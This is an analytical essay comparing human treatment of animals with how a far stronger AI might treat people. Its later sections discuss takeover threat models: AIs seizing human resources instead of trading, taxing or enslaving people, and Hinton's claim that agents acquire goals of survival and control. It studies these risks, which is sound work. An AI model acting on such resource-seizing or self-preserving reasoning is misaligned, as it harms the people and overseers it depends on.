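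For years, British politicians have promised to ban imports of hunting trophies. A bill passed the House of Commons but ran out of time in the House of Lords after supporters of hunting proposed 60 amendments, according to the campaign group Humane Action (2026). More than 44,000 people answered a government consultation and 86% of them wanted a total ban, according to a motion in the UK Parliament (2026), though people who answer such consultations usually care far more about the subject than the average voter. In November a minister said the ban would come when parliamentary time allows, according to ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy ban timing* (2026).

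Botswana, Namibia, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe all oppose the British plan to ban hunting trophies, according to Guglielmi's *Regno Unito, il governo intende abolire trofei di caccia*. Polson Majaga, a member of Botswana's parliament, told the BBC that hunting money had paid for fences and solar lights for his constituents, according to MyJoyOnline. Researchers report in the University of Oxford's *UK hunting trophies law would cause more harm than good* that legal trophy hunting was not a major threat to any of the 73 species and subspecies whose trophies entered Britain, though it was a likely or possible local threat to eight.

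A British ban alone would probably cost these countries little, since Britain issued only 41 import permits for trophies between July 2024 and October 2026, according to ShootingUK's *Hunting trophy import ban* (2026). Restrictions in the European Union, a much larger importer, would matter far more. A former Namibian tourism minister fears they would undo the recovery of the country's wildlife, according to Smit's *EU trophy ban puts Namibia’s wildlife gains at risk* (2026).

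The case for hunting as crop protection is much weaker. Botswana's recent quotas of 200 to just over 400 elephants a year are at most about 0.3% of the population, which can grow by several percent a year. Mike Chase of the conservation group Elephants Without Borders told TRT World that hunters shoot large bulls in the dry season, whereas young bulls and family herds raid fields in the rainy season. Hunting therefore helps farmers mainly if they receive the money, and much of it goes elsewhere. Joseph Mbaiwa of the University of Botswana says in TheVoiceBW's *Trophies on the move* that multinational companies dominate wildlife tourism and much of the revenue leaves the country. Masendu (2026) reports in *Botswana holds multi-billion Pula in ivory stockpile* that Botswana also has about 300 tonnes of ivory that trade rules prevent it from selling.

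People who object to trophy hunting have serious reasons, since the elephant suffers and its species is endangered. But if they end the hunting without replacing the income it brings, the animals bring only losses to the people who live near them. Protection is then fragile, because distant supporters can get a law passed but can't watch every field and waterhole. A farmer with a snare or a poisoned carcass can kill protected animals unseen, as British gamekeepers do with hen harriers. Nearby people also vote, and Botswana reversed its hunting ban within five years. Where neighbors earn money from the animals, as with gorilla tourism, they depend on outsiders continuing to visit or pay.

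Elephants and large predators had strong emotional appeal, but mostly to people they did not harm, and they severely disrupted the lives of some of the world's poorest farmers. Payments and hunting income made the animals useful to people living nearby, and in Kenya and Sweden people killed fewer of them. These arrangements combined care, partly funded by outsiders, with exploitation of the animals that hunters shot. They worked less well when payments did not keep up with the costs of living near the animals.

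## Which features went with care, exploitation or elimination

People pay to protect elephants and lions and also kill them, so one feature seldom determines how people treat an animal. The table gives rough ratings of the nine cases on the seven features, and another reader might change some of them. An arrow marks a change over time, and a dash means a feature hardly applies. Laboratory animals and gorillas have two rows each because some fared much better than others.

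| Animals | Usefulness | Emotional appeal | Interference | Replaceability | Cost of restraint | Competition among humans | Human advocates | Outcome, and what came just before a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens and pigs | High | Low | Low | Low | High for one farm, lower if all act | Strong | Some | Exploitation. Some cages went after rules bound every seller |
| Horses | High → modest | High | Low | Low → high | High → low | Strong → weak | Some → many | Exploitation → more care for far fewer horses, after engines took over their work |
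| Laboratory rats and mice | High | Low | – | Low | High | Some | Few | Exploitation |
| Laboratory chimpanzees | High → low | High | – | Low → high | High → low | Weak | Many | Exploitation → care, after scientists found other methods |
| Pet dogs and cats | Company | High | Low | Low | Low | Weak | Many | Care. Turkey removed street dogs after attacks on people |
| Whales | High → low | Low → high | – | Low → high | High → low | Strong → weak | Few → many | Exploitation → care, after stocks collapsed and other oils took over |
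| Wolves and eagles | Hard to see | Low → high | High → low, then high again for wolves | – | High → low, then higher for wolves | Weak | Few → many | Elimination → care, after they became scarce. Wolf hunting resumed after wolves returned |
| Rats and screwworms | None | Very low | High | – | High | Weak | Almost none | Elimination where a method worked, otherwise control |
| Mountain gorillas | Low → high | High | Some, through land | Low | High → low | Weak | Few → many | Decline as a side effect → care with some exploitation, after guards and paying visitors came |
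| Other gorillas | Meat | High | Some, through land | Varies | High | Some | Some | Mostly decline as a side effect |
| Elephants and large predators near farms | Varies | High, mostly far away | High | Varies | High for neighbors | Weak | Many, mostly far away | Mixed. People killed fewer in some places after payments began |

Horses, chimpanzees, whales, wolves, eagles and mountain gorillas all received more care than before. In each case, most of the improvement came after sparing the animals became cheaper or somebody started to pay for it. The animals also had strong appeal by then, so the table alone can't separate the effect of money from the effect of appeal. Horses and chimpanzees help separate them, because people had long liked both while working horses hard and experimenting on chimpanzees.

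Some reforms came while protecting the animals was still expensive. Britain outlawed wanton cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, when it depended on both, and the European Union banned barren cages for hens while people were eating as many eggs as ever. But these laws only limited how people used the animals and did not end the use. The cage ban also spread its cost across all producers.

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features, and several rules could fit every row. Pairs of animals that differ in one respect and match in most others give better evidence.

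### Matched pairs

Pigs and dogs are both social mammals that learn quickly. In 2021 Candace Croney and Sarah Boysen reported that four pigs had learned to move a cursor on a screen by pushing a joystick with their snouts. People in many countries eat pigs and keep dogs as pets. A difference in ability can't explain much of that contrast. But people have bred dogs for thousands of years to get along with humans, so the comparison is imperfect.

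South Korea provides a closer comparison, because its farm dogs and pet dogs were the same species, though many of the farm dogs were larger. People's liking for dogs in general did little for those raised for meat.

Wolves and dogs are so closely related that they can interbreed, yet American governments paid for dead wolves while ranchers kept dogs. Wolves interfered with farming, while dogs mostly helped. Dogs are also tamer, but Turkey's roundup of street dogs suggests that interference matters even among tame animals.

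Horses and their appeal to people changed little between 1900 and 1960, but engines replaced them and their numbers collapsed. Incomes and cities also grew over this period, but the fall followed the spread of tractors closely enough to make replacement by far the most likely main cause. This comparison is more informative about numbers than about welfare. A riding horse in 1960 probably had an easier life than one that had pulled a streetcar.

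The mouse is the closest comparison, since the same species falls under different rules as a laboratory subject, a pet and a pest. But the comparison is mainly about law, and a kind householder may treat a pest better than the law requires.

In Sweden, poachers killed male wolverines far more often than females, whose litters earned herders money. Both sexes lived on the same land, near the same people, so the payments are a good explanation for the gap, as is the presence of people who checked the dens.

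### What predicts spending on endangered species

Government records let researchers test this on hundreds of species. Under the US Endangered Species Act, officials must use only scientific evidence to decide which species to list. They then rank the listed species by level of threat, chance of recovery and genetic distinctiveness, and this ranking guides spending.

Metrick and Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, compared these rules with what the government did. They distinguished "scientific" traits, such as how endangered a species is, from "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether people consider it a higher form of life. The visceral traits mattered much more overall. According to a summary by the University of Texas (2014), science had some influence on which species the government listed, but visceral and political traits had more influence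 on how agencies spent money.

In an earlier paper on the same question, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman also found that agencies spent more on animals at lower risk of extinction. They cite the bald eagle and the grizzly bear as examples of animals that received a lot of attention despite fairly low risk.

In *Decision-Making in Endangered Species Management*, Borck repeated the analysis with more species and spending data from 1989 to 1997. He began with 678 kinds of vertebrate that a conservation group had rated as vulnerable, and estimated the chance that the government had listed each one. The table compares animals of the same length (about 55 centimeters) and degree of danger.

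| Kind of animal | Estimated chance of being on the list |
|---|---|
| Bird | 72% |
| Reptile | 64% |
| Mammal | 59% |
| Fish | 38% |
| Amphibian | 17% |

Longer animals were also more likely to be on the list. That advantage disappeared when Borck left out species listed before 1982, the year Congress told the agency to consider only science. The differences between most kinds of animal remained.

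Borck then examined spending on about 260 listed species. His estimates imply that, with other factors held constant, a species twice as long as another received about 50% more money, and a species one step safer on the conservation group's scale received more than twice as much. Borck suggests that famous animals may get help earlier and so be in less danger by the time they are listed, but he had no measure of fame to test this.

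Conflict with economic development had the largest effect. A species that stood in the way of projects received about four times as much as one that didn't, while species with the highest priority received only about two and a half times as much as those with the lowest. Officially, conflict should only break ties between species with the same priority.

The Act can block a dam or a logging plan that threatens a listed animal, so developers and politicians have a reason to want the species to recover. This probably explains part of the extra money, which seems to contradict the idea that animals fare badly when they get in people's way.

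Five of the seven best-funded entries were populations of salmon, which people also catch for food. The northern spotted owl, which lives in valuable timber, came fifth. The best-funded salmon received nearly $20 million a year in 1990 dollars, while the clear creek gambusia, a critically endangered fish, received $760.

Borck concludes that officials appear to favor the "cute and fuzzy". That describes the list of protected species better than the budget, where mammals received no more money than fish did once he accounted for size and conflict. The link between size and spending may also partly reflect cost, because large animals usually need more land. Borck warns against reading his results as proof of causes, and his data are nearly thirty years old.

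People's feelings can influence officials through public pressure. Ando found in *Delay on the Path to the Endangered Species List* that between 1990 and 1994, public support substantially sped up a species' progress toward listing, and opposition slowed it. In a survey by Donald Coursey of the University of Chicago, described in High Country News' *Charisma counts*, people ranked bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzlies highest, and rats, bats, beetles and mussels lowest. Federal spending followed a similar order, and recovering a single Florida panther cost nearly $5 million.

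Worldwide conservation funding is also uneven. The projects in Benoit Guénard's study received $1.93 billion over 25 years, or less than $80 million a year, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Who Gets the Lion's Share* (2025). Vertebrates received 82.9% of the money, according to EcoWatch, and amphibians less than 2.8%. *Global shortfalls in documented actions to conserve biodiversity* used international databases and found conservation work insufficient or absent for 58% of threatened land species, though the databases may miss some projects.

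Rarity doesn't reliably attract attention either. *Too threatened to try*, a study of rays and skates, reports that researchers tend to avoid the most threatened species. Its example is the Java stingaree, a small, plain ray that scientists hardly studied before it became the first marine fish known to have died out because of people.

### Sympathy and evolutionary distance

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested whether people feel more for species whose ancestors separated from ours more recently. They analyzed answers from 2,347 European adults about 52 species, including humans, other animals, four plants and a fungus.

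Each participant saw 22 pairs of photographs. About half chose the species whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and the others chose the one they would save first if both were in danger of death.

People mostly chose the species more closely related to humans. On the rescue question, the most popular species was chosen in 79% of its pairs and the least popular in 8%. Sympathy declined with evolutionary distance for species whose lineages split from ours up to roughly 565 million years ago, a figure with a wide margin of error, and was about equally low for more distant species. The tick did much worse than its distance predicted, while the great white shark and the oak did better. Miralles and colleagues suggest that dislike of parasites may have counted against the tick and that large size may have helped the other two.

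These results help explain why apes have more protection than fish, but they explain much less about the mammals in the nine cases. Pigs, dogs, wolves, horses and whales all belong to a branch of mammals that separated from the human line roughly 90 million years ago, yet people have treated them very differently. Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals because breeders have probably shaped them to suit human tastes, so their study couldn't compare pigs with dogs. All their participants were European, and people in other societies may feel differently.

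### How eating an animal changes what people think of its mind

People may also adjust their view of an animal to fit what they do to it. In the first study in *Don't Mind Meat* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012), 71 Australian students rated 32 animals on mental capacities such as pain, fear and memory. After excluding the eight vegetarians, the study found that students were less willing to eat the animals they thought had more of a mind (a correlation of −0.42). This could mean that people avoid eating clever animals, or that they play down the minds of animals they already eat.

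To separate these explanations, Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat eaters pictures of a cow and a sheep in grass, describing one as moving to another paddock and the other as going to slaughter. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mind of the animal changing paddocks 4.30 on average and the mind of the animal going to slaughter 4.08. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat soon also rated food animals' minds lower, and lower ratings were associated with fewer bad feelings about eating the animals.

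*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters. It found a similar correlation across animals, −0.45, and average scores of 4.81 for the grazing animal and 4.66 for the one going to slaughter. The gap is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Both teams had everyone rate the grazing animal first, so part of the drop could come from rating a second animal. Jacobs and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the cow or the lamb came first, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

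Boyka Bratanova and her colleagues found a similar result in 2011, when they asked people to read about an unfamiliar animal in a distant country. Learning that people there considered the animal food made readers think it less able to suffer, and they then cared less about it. Whether humans had killed the animal made no difference.

Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan reported in 2016 that describing an animal as intelligent raised the moral standing people gave to a tapir or an invented creature, but not to a pig. Yet participants expected information about pigs' intelligence to matter to someone else. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, writes that people often feel more compassion for octopuses after learning how intelligent they are. Learning that an animal is intelligent probably increases people's concern most when they don't regularly eat that animal.

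People can slaughter animals without having an unusually low opinion of their minds. Crawshaw and Piazza cite a 2020 study in which pig farmers rated pigs' mental capacities no lower than other people did. In their own survey, people who credited cows with more ability felt more conflict about meat (correlation 0.50), but conflict was more closely linked to believing that good alternatives to meat exist (0.82). This fits the importance of replaceability in the nine cases, although people who already dislike eating meat may be readier to believe in alternatives.

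In 2019, Lucius Caviola and his colleagues published a scale that measures speciesism, which means giving a being less moral weight because of its species. People's scores changed little over four weeks. People with higher scores also tended to hold more racist, sexist and homophobic attitudes. The scores helped predict how much money and time people gave to help animals, and what food they chose.

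Some of this attitude seems to develop with age. In 2021 Matti Wilks, Caviola and others gave 622 children and adults dilemmas about whether to save people or animals. Almost all the adults chose one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Children aged five to nine often chose several dogs over one person, and most chose ten pigs over one person. But the children valued pigs less than dogs, so that distinction starts early.

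### Simple rules and their exceptions

Usefulness seems to keep animals numerous only when somebody controls them and expects to gain by keeping them alive. It kept chickens, pigs and laboratory mice numerous without protecting their welfare, and did the same for horses until engines replaced them. Nobody controlled whales, and demand for their oil nearly destroyed them. Usefulness can also improve animals' welfare, as with heated hen houses and the gorillas that tourists pay to see, but only as far as the improvement is profitable.

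Being appealing to humans can protect an animal's welfare, but it doesn't always, and the pets it helps are few compared with farmed animals. Pugs' appeal gave breeders a reason to produce dogs that struggle to breathe, and the Yangtze river dolphin's appeal didn't save it. Some animals with little appeal have gained protection, such as octopuses in European law and caged hens.

A third possible rule is that people kill animals that interfere with them unless rarity or distance prevents it. This fits wolves and sparrows, but rarity doesn't always prevent killing, since governments kept paying for dead wolves long after most states had lost them. Voters in distant cities can pass a law against killing an animal, but a farmer living next to elephants may still set a snare. Where a strong law forbids killing, interference can even lead people to spend money on protecting an animal, as with salmon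 and spotted owls. The rule also doesn't explain why some animals died out without bothering anyone, such as the tree snails of French Polynesia.

More of the record fits a broader rule, that people treated animals better when they had to give up little or when others made the sacrifice. This rule fits whales, chimpanzees, wolves and eagles, as well as the cage bans, which add very little to the price of an egg. But it is easy to apply after the fact, because a sacrifice that people have accepted can always look small in hindsight. Some people have also given up a great deal, such as the rangers who died protecting Virunga National Park.

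### How much the animals' own abilities mattered

Intelligence predicted very little about how humans treated animals. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals, yet American laboratories used them until other methods were good enough. Pigs and dogs both learn well, but humans treat them very differently. In the replication by Jacobs and colleagues, perceived mind accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how willing people were to eat the 32 animals. Even this result concerns people's beliefs about animals' minds, and eating animals may partly shape those beliefs.

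An animal's ability to suffer had some influence on how people treated it. Evidence about pain helped bring octopuses into European law, and cruelty laws rest on the idea that animals can feel. But rats can suffer too, and this has hardly protected them from poison.

Other traits mattered more, because they affected what people could gain from an animal or how easily people could remove it. Rats breed fast enough to survive constant killing, while wolves and gorillas don't. Horses and dogs can live and work with people, which gave people a reason to feed them. People probably sympathized with whales because they happened to find whale song beautiful. Understanding their situation better would not have let any of these animals change it.

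### What attitude surveys leave out

Most studies of sympathy measure what people say or click on. People give up nothing when they choose to save a photographed shark, whereas sparing a whale in 1930 cost a fleet money. The scale by Caviola and colleagues is more informative because they linked it to donations and food choices, though these were still small decisions.

People's behavior can also change without their attitudes changing. Payments apparently reduced the killing of lions in Kenya and wolverines in Sweden, but compensation in Wisconsin didn't make people more tolerant of wolves. The reverse also happens, as when people vote for better farms but still buy the cheapest eggs.

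Public opinion matters less when a few people make the decision. Most South Koreans supported the ban on dog meat, but the farmers who owned the dogs decided what happened to them.

Surveys also can't detect harm that people don't know they are causing, such as the effect of phone purchases on gorillas or of a cattle painkiller on India's vultures.

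## What people can do that animals cannot

None of the animals in the nine cases could do much about how people treated them. Whales could not negotiate with whalers, and courts heard cases about wolves only because people sued on their behalf. People living beside a stronger AI could talk to it, own property, form governments and go to court. They can also foresee it and decide whether to build it. Each of these abilities offers some protection, but most depend on conditions that a superintelligent AI might remove.

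### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans often hear that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this is not because ants have nothing to offer. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase insects off crops, or leave a kitchen when asked.

Grace supposes that $5 a day would tempt a million ants away from foraging, since they eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. From the time meat ants take to strip a small carcass, she estimates that a colony moves about 70 grams a day. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. People can't make this deal because they have no way to explain it to the ants, and an ant might not remember a promise for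 five minutes.

Grace thinks ants are a misleading comparison because an AI could tell people what it wanted. Even if people couldn't understand most of the AI's thoughts, a simple offer such as "move away and I won't kill you" could leave both sides better off. But she concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while an AI may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to the AI than ants could be to people. This might not happen as soon as the AI becomes powerful, so people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

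Grace points out that nobody can steal a service, which partly answers the usual objection that an AI could take or replace whatever people offer. Humans can kill ants and take their crumbs but can't force them to clean a pipe, though only because ants understand threats no better than offers. People understand both, and for thousands of years slave owners have used threats to make people work. Horses and dogs learn human commands better than most animals, and people put them to work. Language would therefore make people more useful to an AI, but people have often exploited animals for being useful.

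### Comparative advantage and robbery

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal sides. Under the law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky gives the example of two invented countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

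| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both save time because Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5. Sylvania is worse at both jobs, but it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes.

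If Freedonia is an AI and Sylvania is humanity, this calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because it compares trading only with not trading. Suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's fields and bakeries and save five hours, after counting the cost of the invasion. Trade saves it only one hour, so it would do better to invade. Yudkowsky objects that the theory assumes Sylvania's workers will go on existing.

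The theory also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. An AI might get more from the land, food and energy a person needs than that person's work is worth, just as many farm horses' work stopped being worth their feed. The economics writer Noah Smith expects well-paid jobs to survive because the supply of AI is limited. But he makes an exception for a world in which AI can turn the energy people need into more computing, according to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026).

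An AI would need a reason to spare Earth, even though some people reply that the planet is too small for it to bother with. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that could capture all the Sun's light would give up only that share by sparing Earth, the equivalent of the billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would still need a reason to give away the $77. Animals generally fared better when people gave up little by sparing them, but they also needed people who liked them or could profit from them.

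US dealings with Native Americans show people choosing between trade and robbery. According to The American Conservative, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that settlers and tribes fought or bargained over land depending on which took fewer resources. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. The government then formed a standing army, so settlers no longer had to fight themselves, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. The timing fits the theory, although the number of settlers was also growing fast.

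In *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis in economics, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid for land. A stronger party that prefers trade to war may still offer very bad terms if both sides know it would win a war.

### A greedy AI that holds back

Some economists think a stronger party has reasons of its own not to take everything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants as much as it can get. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. As long as governments can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys it. Thompson then gradually takes away people's protections.

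If governments can no longer punish the AI but other equally strong AIs exist, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can take everything, which makes people leave, or skim a smaller amount each year. With invented numbers, taking everything might yield 100 in the first year and 20 a year afterward, while skimming might yield 50 every year. The AI's choice depends on how much it values next year's income compared with this year's.

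| Value of next year's income, compared with this year's | Total value of taking everything | Total value of skimming |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280 | 500 |
| 50% | 120 | 100 |

With these numbers, the AI skims if it values next year's income at least 62.5% as much as this year's. In general, it skims if δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where *S* is the income from taking everything, *s* is the yearly income after people leave, *T* is the yearly income from skimming, and δ is the AI's patience, the percentage in the table.

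Thompson applies the same condition to a single dominant AI that people cannot escape. People who lose everything stop producing much, so a patient AI would tax them, as a sensible dictator does, rather than take everything. The economist Mancur Olson called such a ruler's stake in the subjects' output an "encompassing interest".

In Thompson's harshest case, the AI has only one chance to steal anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and an AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance. He adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

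Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He therefore warns against a safety proposal to build AIs that care only about the near future. This is meant to make them less likely to seek power, but he thinks a powerful AI with short-term goals would be quicker to rob people.

His argument successfully shows that an AI's indifference to people doesn't by itself make it want to take everything. But the protection it describes has several weaknesses:

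- **The AI has to need human output.** Thompson argues that it would leave zinc production to people because its own time is better spent elsewhere. This is comparative advantage again, and it fails if robots can produce the zinc for less than it costs to keep people alive, or if the land under people's homes is worth more than what they make.
- **A long life doesn't guarantee patience.** Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it could live indefinitely. But Clark's imaginary whaling company killed its whales because its money grew faster elsewhere than the whales did. An AI whose factories doubled their output every year would have a similar reason not to wait for people to produce more.
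- **People have to refuse together.** Thompson treats humanity as one player. In practice, the AI could offer food or safety to anyone who went back to work, and hungry people would find it hard to hold out.
- **Survival may not be pleasant.** Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and expects a patient owner to provide food, health care and education if these raised output. Farmers heat hen houses for the same reason. In the terms used earlier, this would be exploitation.

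Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, much as people harmed India's vultures. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would be willing to offer more if the harm was worse. But they would need to have something that the AI wanted and couldn't easily get for itself.

### Property, law and organization

People can act together in ways that animals can't, such as by striking, voting, raising armies and writing laws that bind strangers. The economist Robin Hanson argues, in Mohseni's summary, that it matters more for people and AIs to accept the same law than to share values. Under such a law, people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do.

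The law could most plausibly protect people from AIs if many AIs relied on the same law to settle their own disputes. An AI that saw other AIs robbing people might worry about its own property, and so have reason to object. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that humans and AIs both gain from continued trade. But they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from humans and have no reason to fear them.

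The Cherokee case shows how little law can do to protect people from a stronger party determined to ignore it. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. In 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee to move west anyway, and thousands died. The government based the removal on a treaty that only a small group of Cherokee had signed, so counting treaties and battles can make the period look more peaceful than it was.

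Law has often protected weak people from strong ones, but usually because other powerful people were willing to enforce it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues argue that governments and economies have served people partly because they depended on people's work and thought. A government that could collect its revenue from automated companies and defend itself with machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens, even if its laws stayed the same on paper for years.

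### Harari's cows

In Business Today's *'There won't be money anymore'*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that humans took over the planet because banks, courts, religions and states let millions of them cooperate. He thinks people could lose control of these institutions without any revolt by machines. He calls AIs "bureaucratic natives" because they can handle these systems far better than people can. An AI can remember all of a bank's transactions, for example, which no human banker can do.

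Plant Based News quotes Harari's example of a cow that dies because changes in bond prices and the dollar bankrupted the company that owned it. The cow could not understand this even if someone explained it. Harari expects AIs to create a financial system too complex for the human brain, and says "In 10 years, we could be the cows". In Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he calls this outcome "likely".

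These interviews give little support for the ten-year date, but Harari has made a more careful version of the argument. According to The Sociable's *AI in the Financial System Could Be 'The End of Democracy'*, he told the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that perhaps 1% of people really understood finance, and asked what would happen if that number fell to zero. On this account, most people already depend on a system they don't understand, and they are protected because a few experts do understand it and governments can hold those experts to account.

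People can still control things they don't fully understand. Most passengers don't know how a jet engine works, but inspectors can ground the plane. Regulators could likewise ban any financial product that no human can explain. Harari doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and HotNews' *Yuval Noah Harari* reports his view that people are still responsible for how AI systems are designed and controlled. This argument is weaker if regulators have to ask an AI what is going wrong, or if shutting the system down would wreck the economy, as Minsky feared for defense computers.

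The comparison also puts too much weight on understanding. A cow that understood the bond market would still go to slaughter. Many enslaved people in the United States knew that an owner's debts could lead to their sale, and could do nothing to prevent it. The relevant difference between people and cows is that people can act on what they know, by voting, suing or withdrawing their money. Harari's warning matters most if people also lose those powers.

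### Foreseeing and delaying

If people chose not to build a superintelligent AI, they wouldn't need any of the other protections. A delay could also give them time to learn how to make such an AI safe.

Competition makes stopping AI development difficult. Yudkowsky points out that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen other companies would carry on, and he calls for a treaty to shut down the development of superintelligent AI everywhere. Some people building AI now also support slowing down. Plant Based News reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for an industry-wide slowdown, more coordination between companies, and government regulation.

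Countries banned whaling only once most of them had little left to lose by doing so, but a halt to AI would have to come while the technology was extremely profitable, because AI might be impossible to stop later. The people who run AI companies have a motive to stop that whalers lacked, since they and their families would face the danger too. But an executive who thinks a rival will build the AI anyway may decide that stopping would achieve nothing.

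### What lasts as the gap widens

Mohseni's model helps explain why people's bargaining power could shrink. Suppose people and an AI divide the world's resources, and AI has made those resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before. How much the AI will give up for a deal depends on how well it could do without people.

| What the AI could produce without people, as a share of what it produces with their help | Most it would give up for a deal | Could people get the fifth they need? |
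|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% of the resources | Yes |
| 90% | 10% of the resources | No |

In this model, an AI's ability matters only if it reduces the AI's need for people. Mohseni assumes this need will shrink as AI improves, but acknowledges that it might not if new kinds of human work keep appearing.

People can make up for some of their lost usefulness with threats. If they could destroy 15% of the AI's potential output, even an AI that could produce 90% of it alone would give up as much as 25% of the resources to avoid a fight. But for an AI ten times as productive, the same damage would be only 1.5% of its output. People might try to strike a deal early, while they are still strong, but an AI that is growing more powerful can't easily convince them that it will keep the deal later.

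As the gap between people and AI widened, human work and legal rights would therefore probably lose value, and people would probably become less able to threaten an AI or understand the institutions that govern them. Their ability to leave one AI for a rival depends more on how many AIs there are, and whether they cooperate, than on how far ahead of people they are.

People would keep the advantage of language, because even a vastly more capable AI could understand what they said. They could tell it exactly what hurts them and what they want, which no hen can do with a farmer. This would help a great deal, but only if the AI cared about them. People can also still choose not to build such an AI, but they would lose that choice once they had built one they couldn't stop.

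## How an AI would differ from humans as the stronger party

An AI would lack some of the traits that lead humans to spare animals. Human adults care for helpless young for many years, and some of that tenderness extends to other species. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that large eyes, a round head and clumsy movements make adults want to look after a baby, and that young animals with these features have the same effect. The photograph study found that people also tend to favor animals more closely related to them. An AI has no young and no evolutionary relatives, so any tenderness toward people would have to come from its makers or its training.

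An AI's lack of human ancestry also removes some dangers, since it would not inherit a taste for meat or a fear of wolves. But most of the people who harmed gorillas and vultures were not hostile to them, so an AI could do great harm without hostile instincts.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He argued that smart AI agents will quickly acquire the goals of staying alive and getting more control, so people can't expect to keep them submissive. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby", as Harrison Dupré reports in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*.

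Hinton returned to the idea at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his remark that humans grant chickens no rights because they think themselves smarter. He also said an AI that could rewrite its own code might keep its caring drive, and compared it to a mother whose baby cries at night. She may want to sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer.

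The argument is sound but incomplete. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it already has, so an AI that cared about people would try to keep caring about them. But it would protect a slightly mistaken idea of what is good for people just as firmly, so its makers would have to get that idea right the first time.

Nobody has a reliable method for making an AI care for humans as a mother cares for her child, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, Hinton answered "Not really". *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an early attempt, in which a network learns to care and pursuing its own reward afterward can't weaken that care. A superintelligent AI that could redesign itself would be a much harder case. Hinton calls the proposal "the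 best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our*.

Harrison Dupré objects that the maternal instinct may not exist. Many mothers don't bond with their babies at once, and research suggests that they often learn the attachment over time. This is a fair criticism of Hinton's wording, but it hardly weakens his plan. The plan requires lasting care, however human mothers acquire theirs, and if mothers can learn to care, an AI might too.

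The objection that babies grow up is harder to answer. A mother succeeds when her child no longer needs her, but people would never outgrow a superintelligent AI. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI could end up "spoiling us" and making people passive. People would then be closer to pets than to children, and Sparrow's complaint about kind masters would apply to them.

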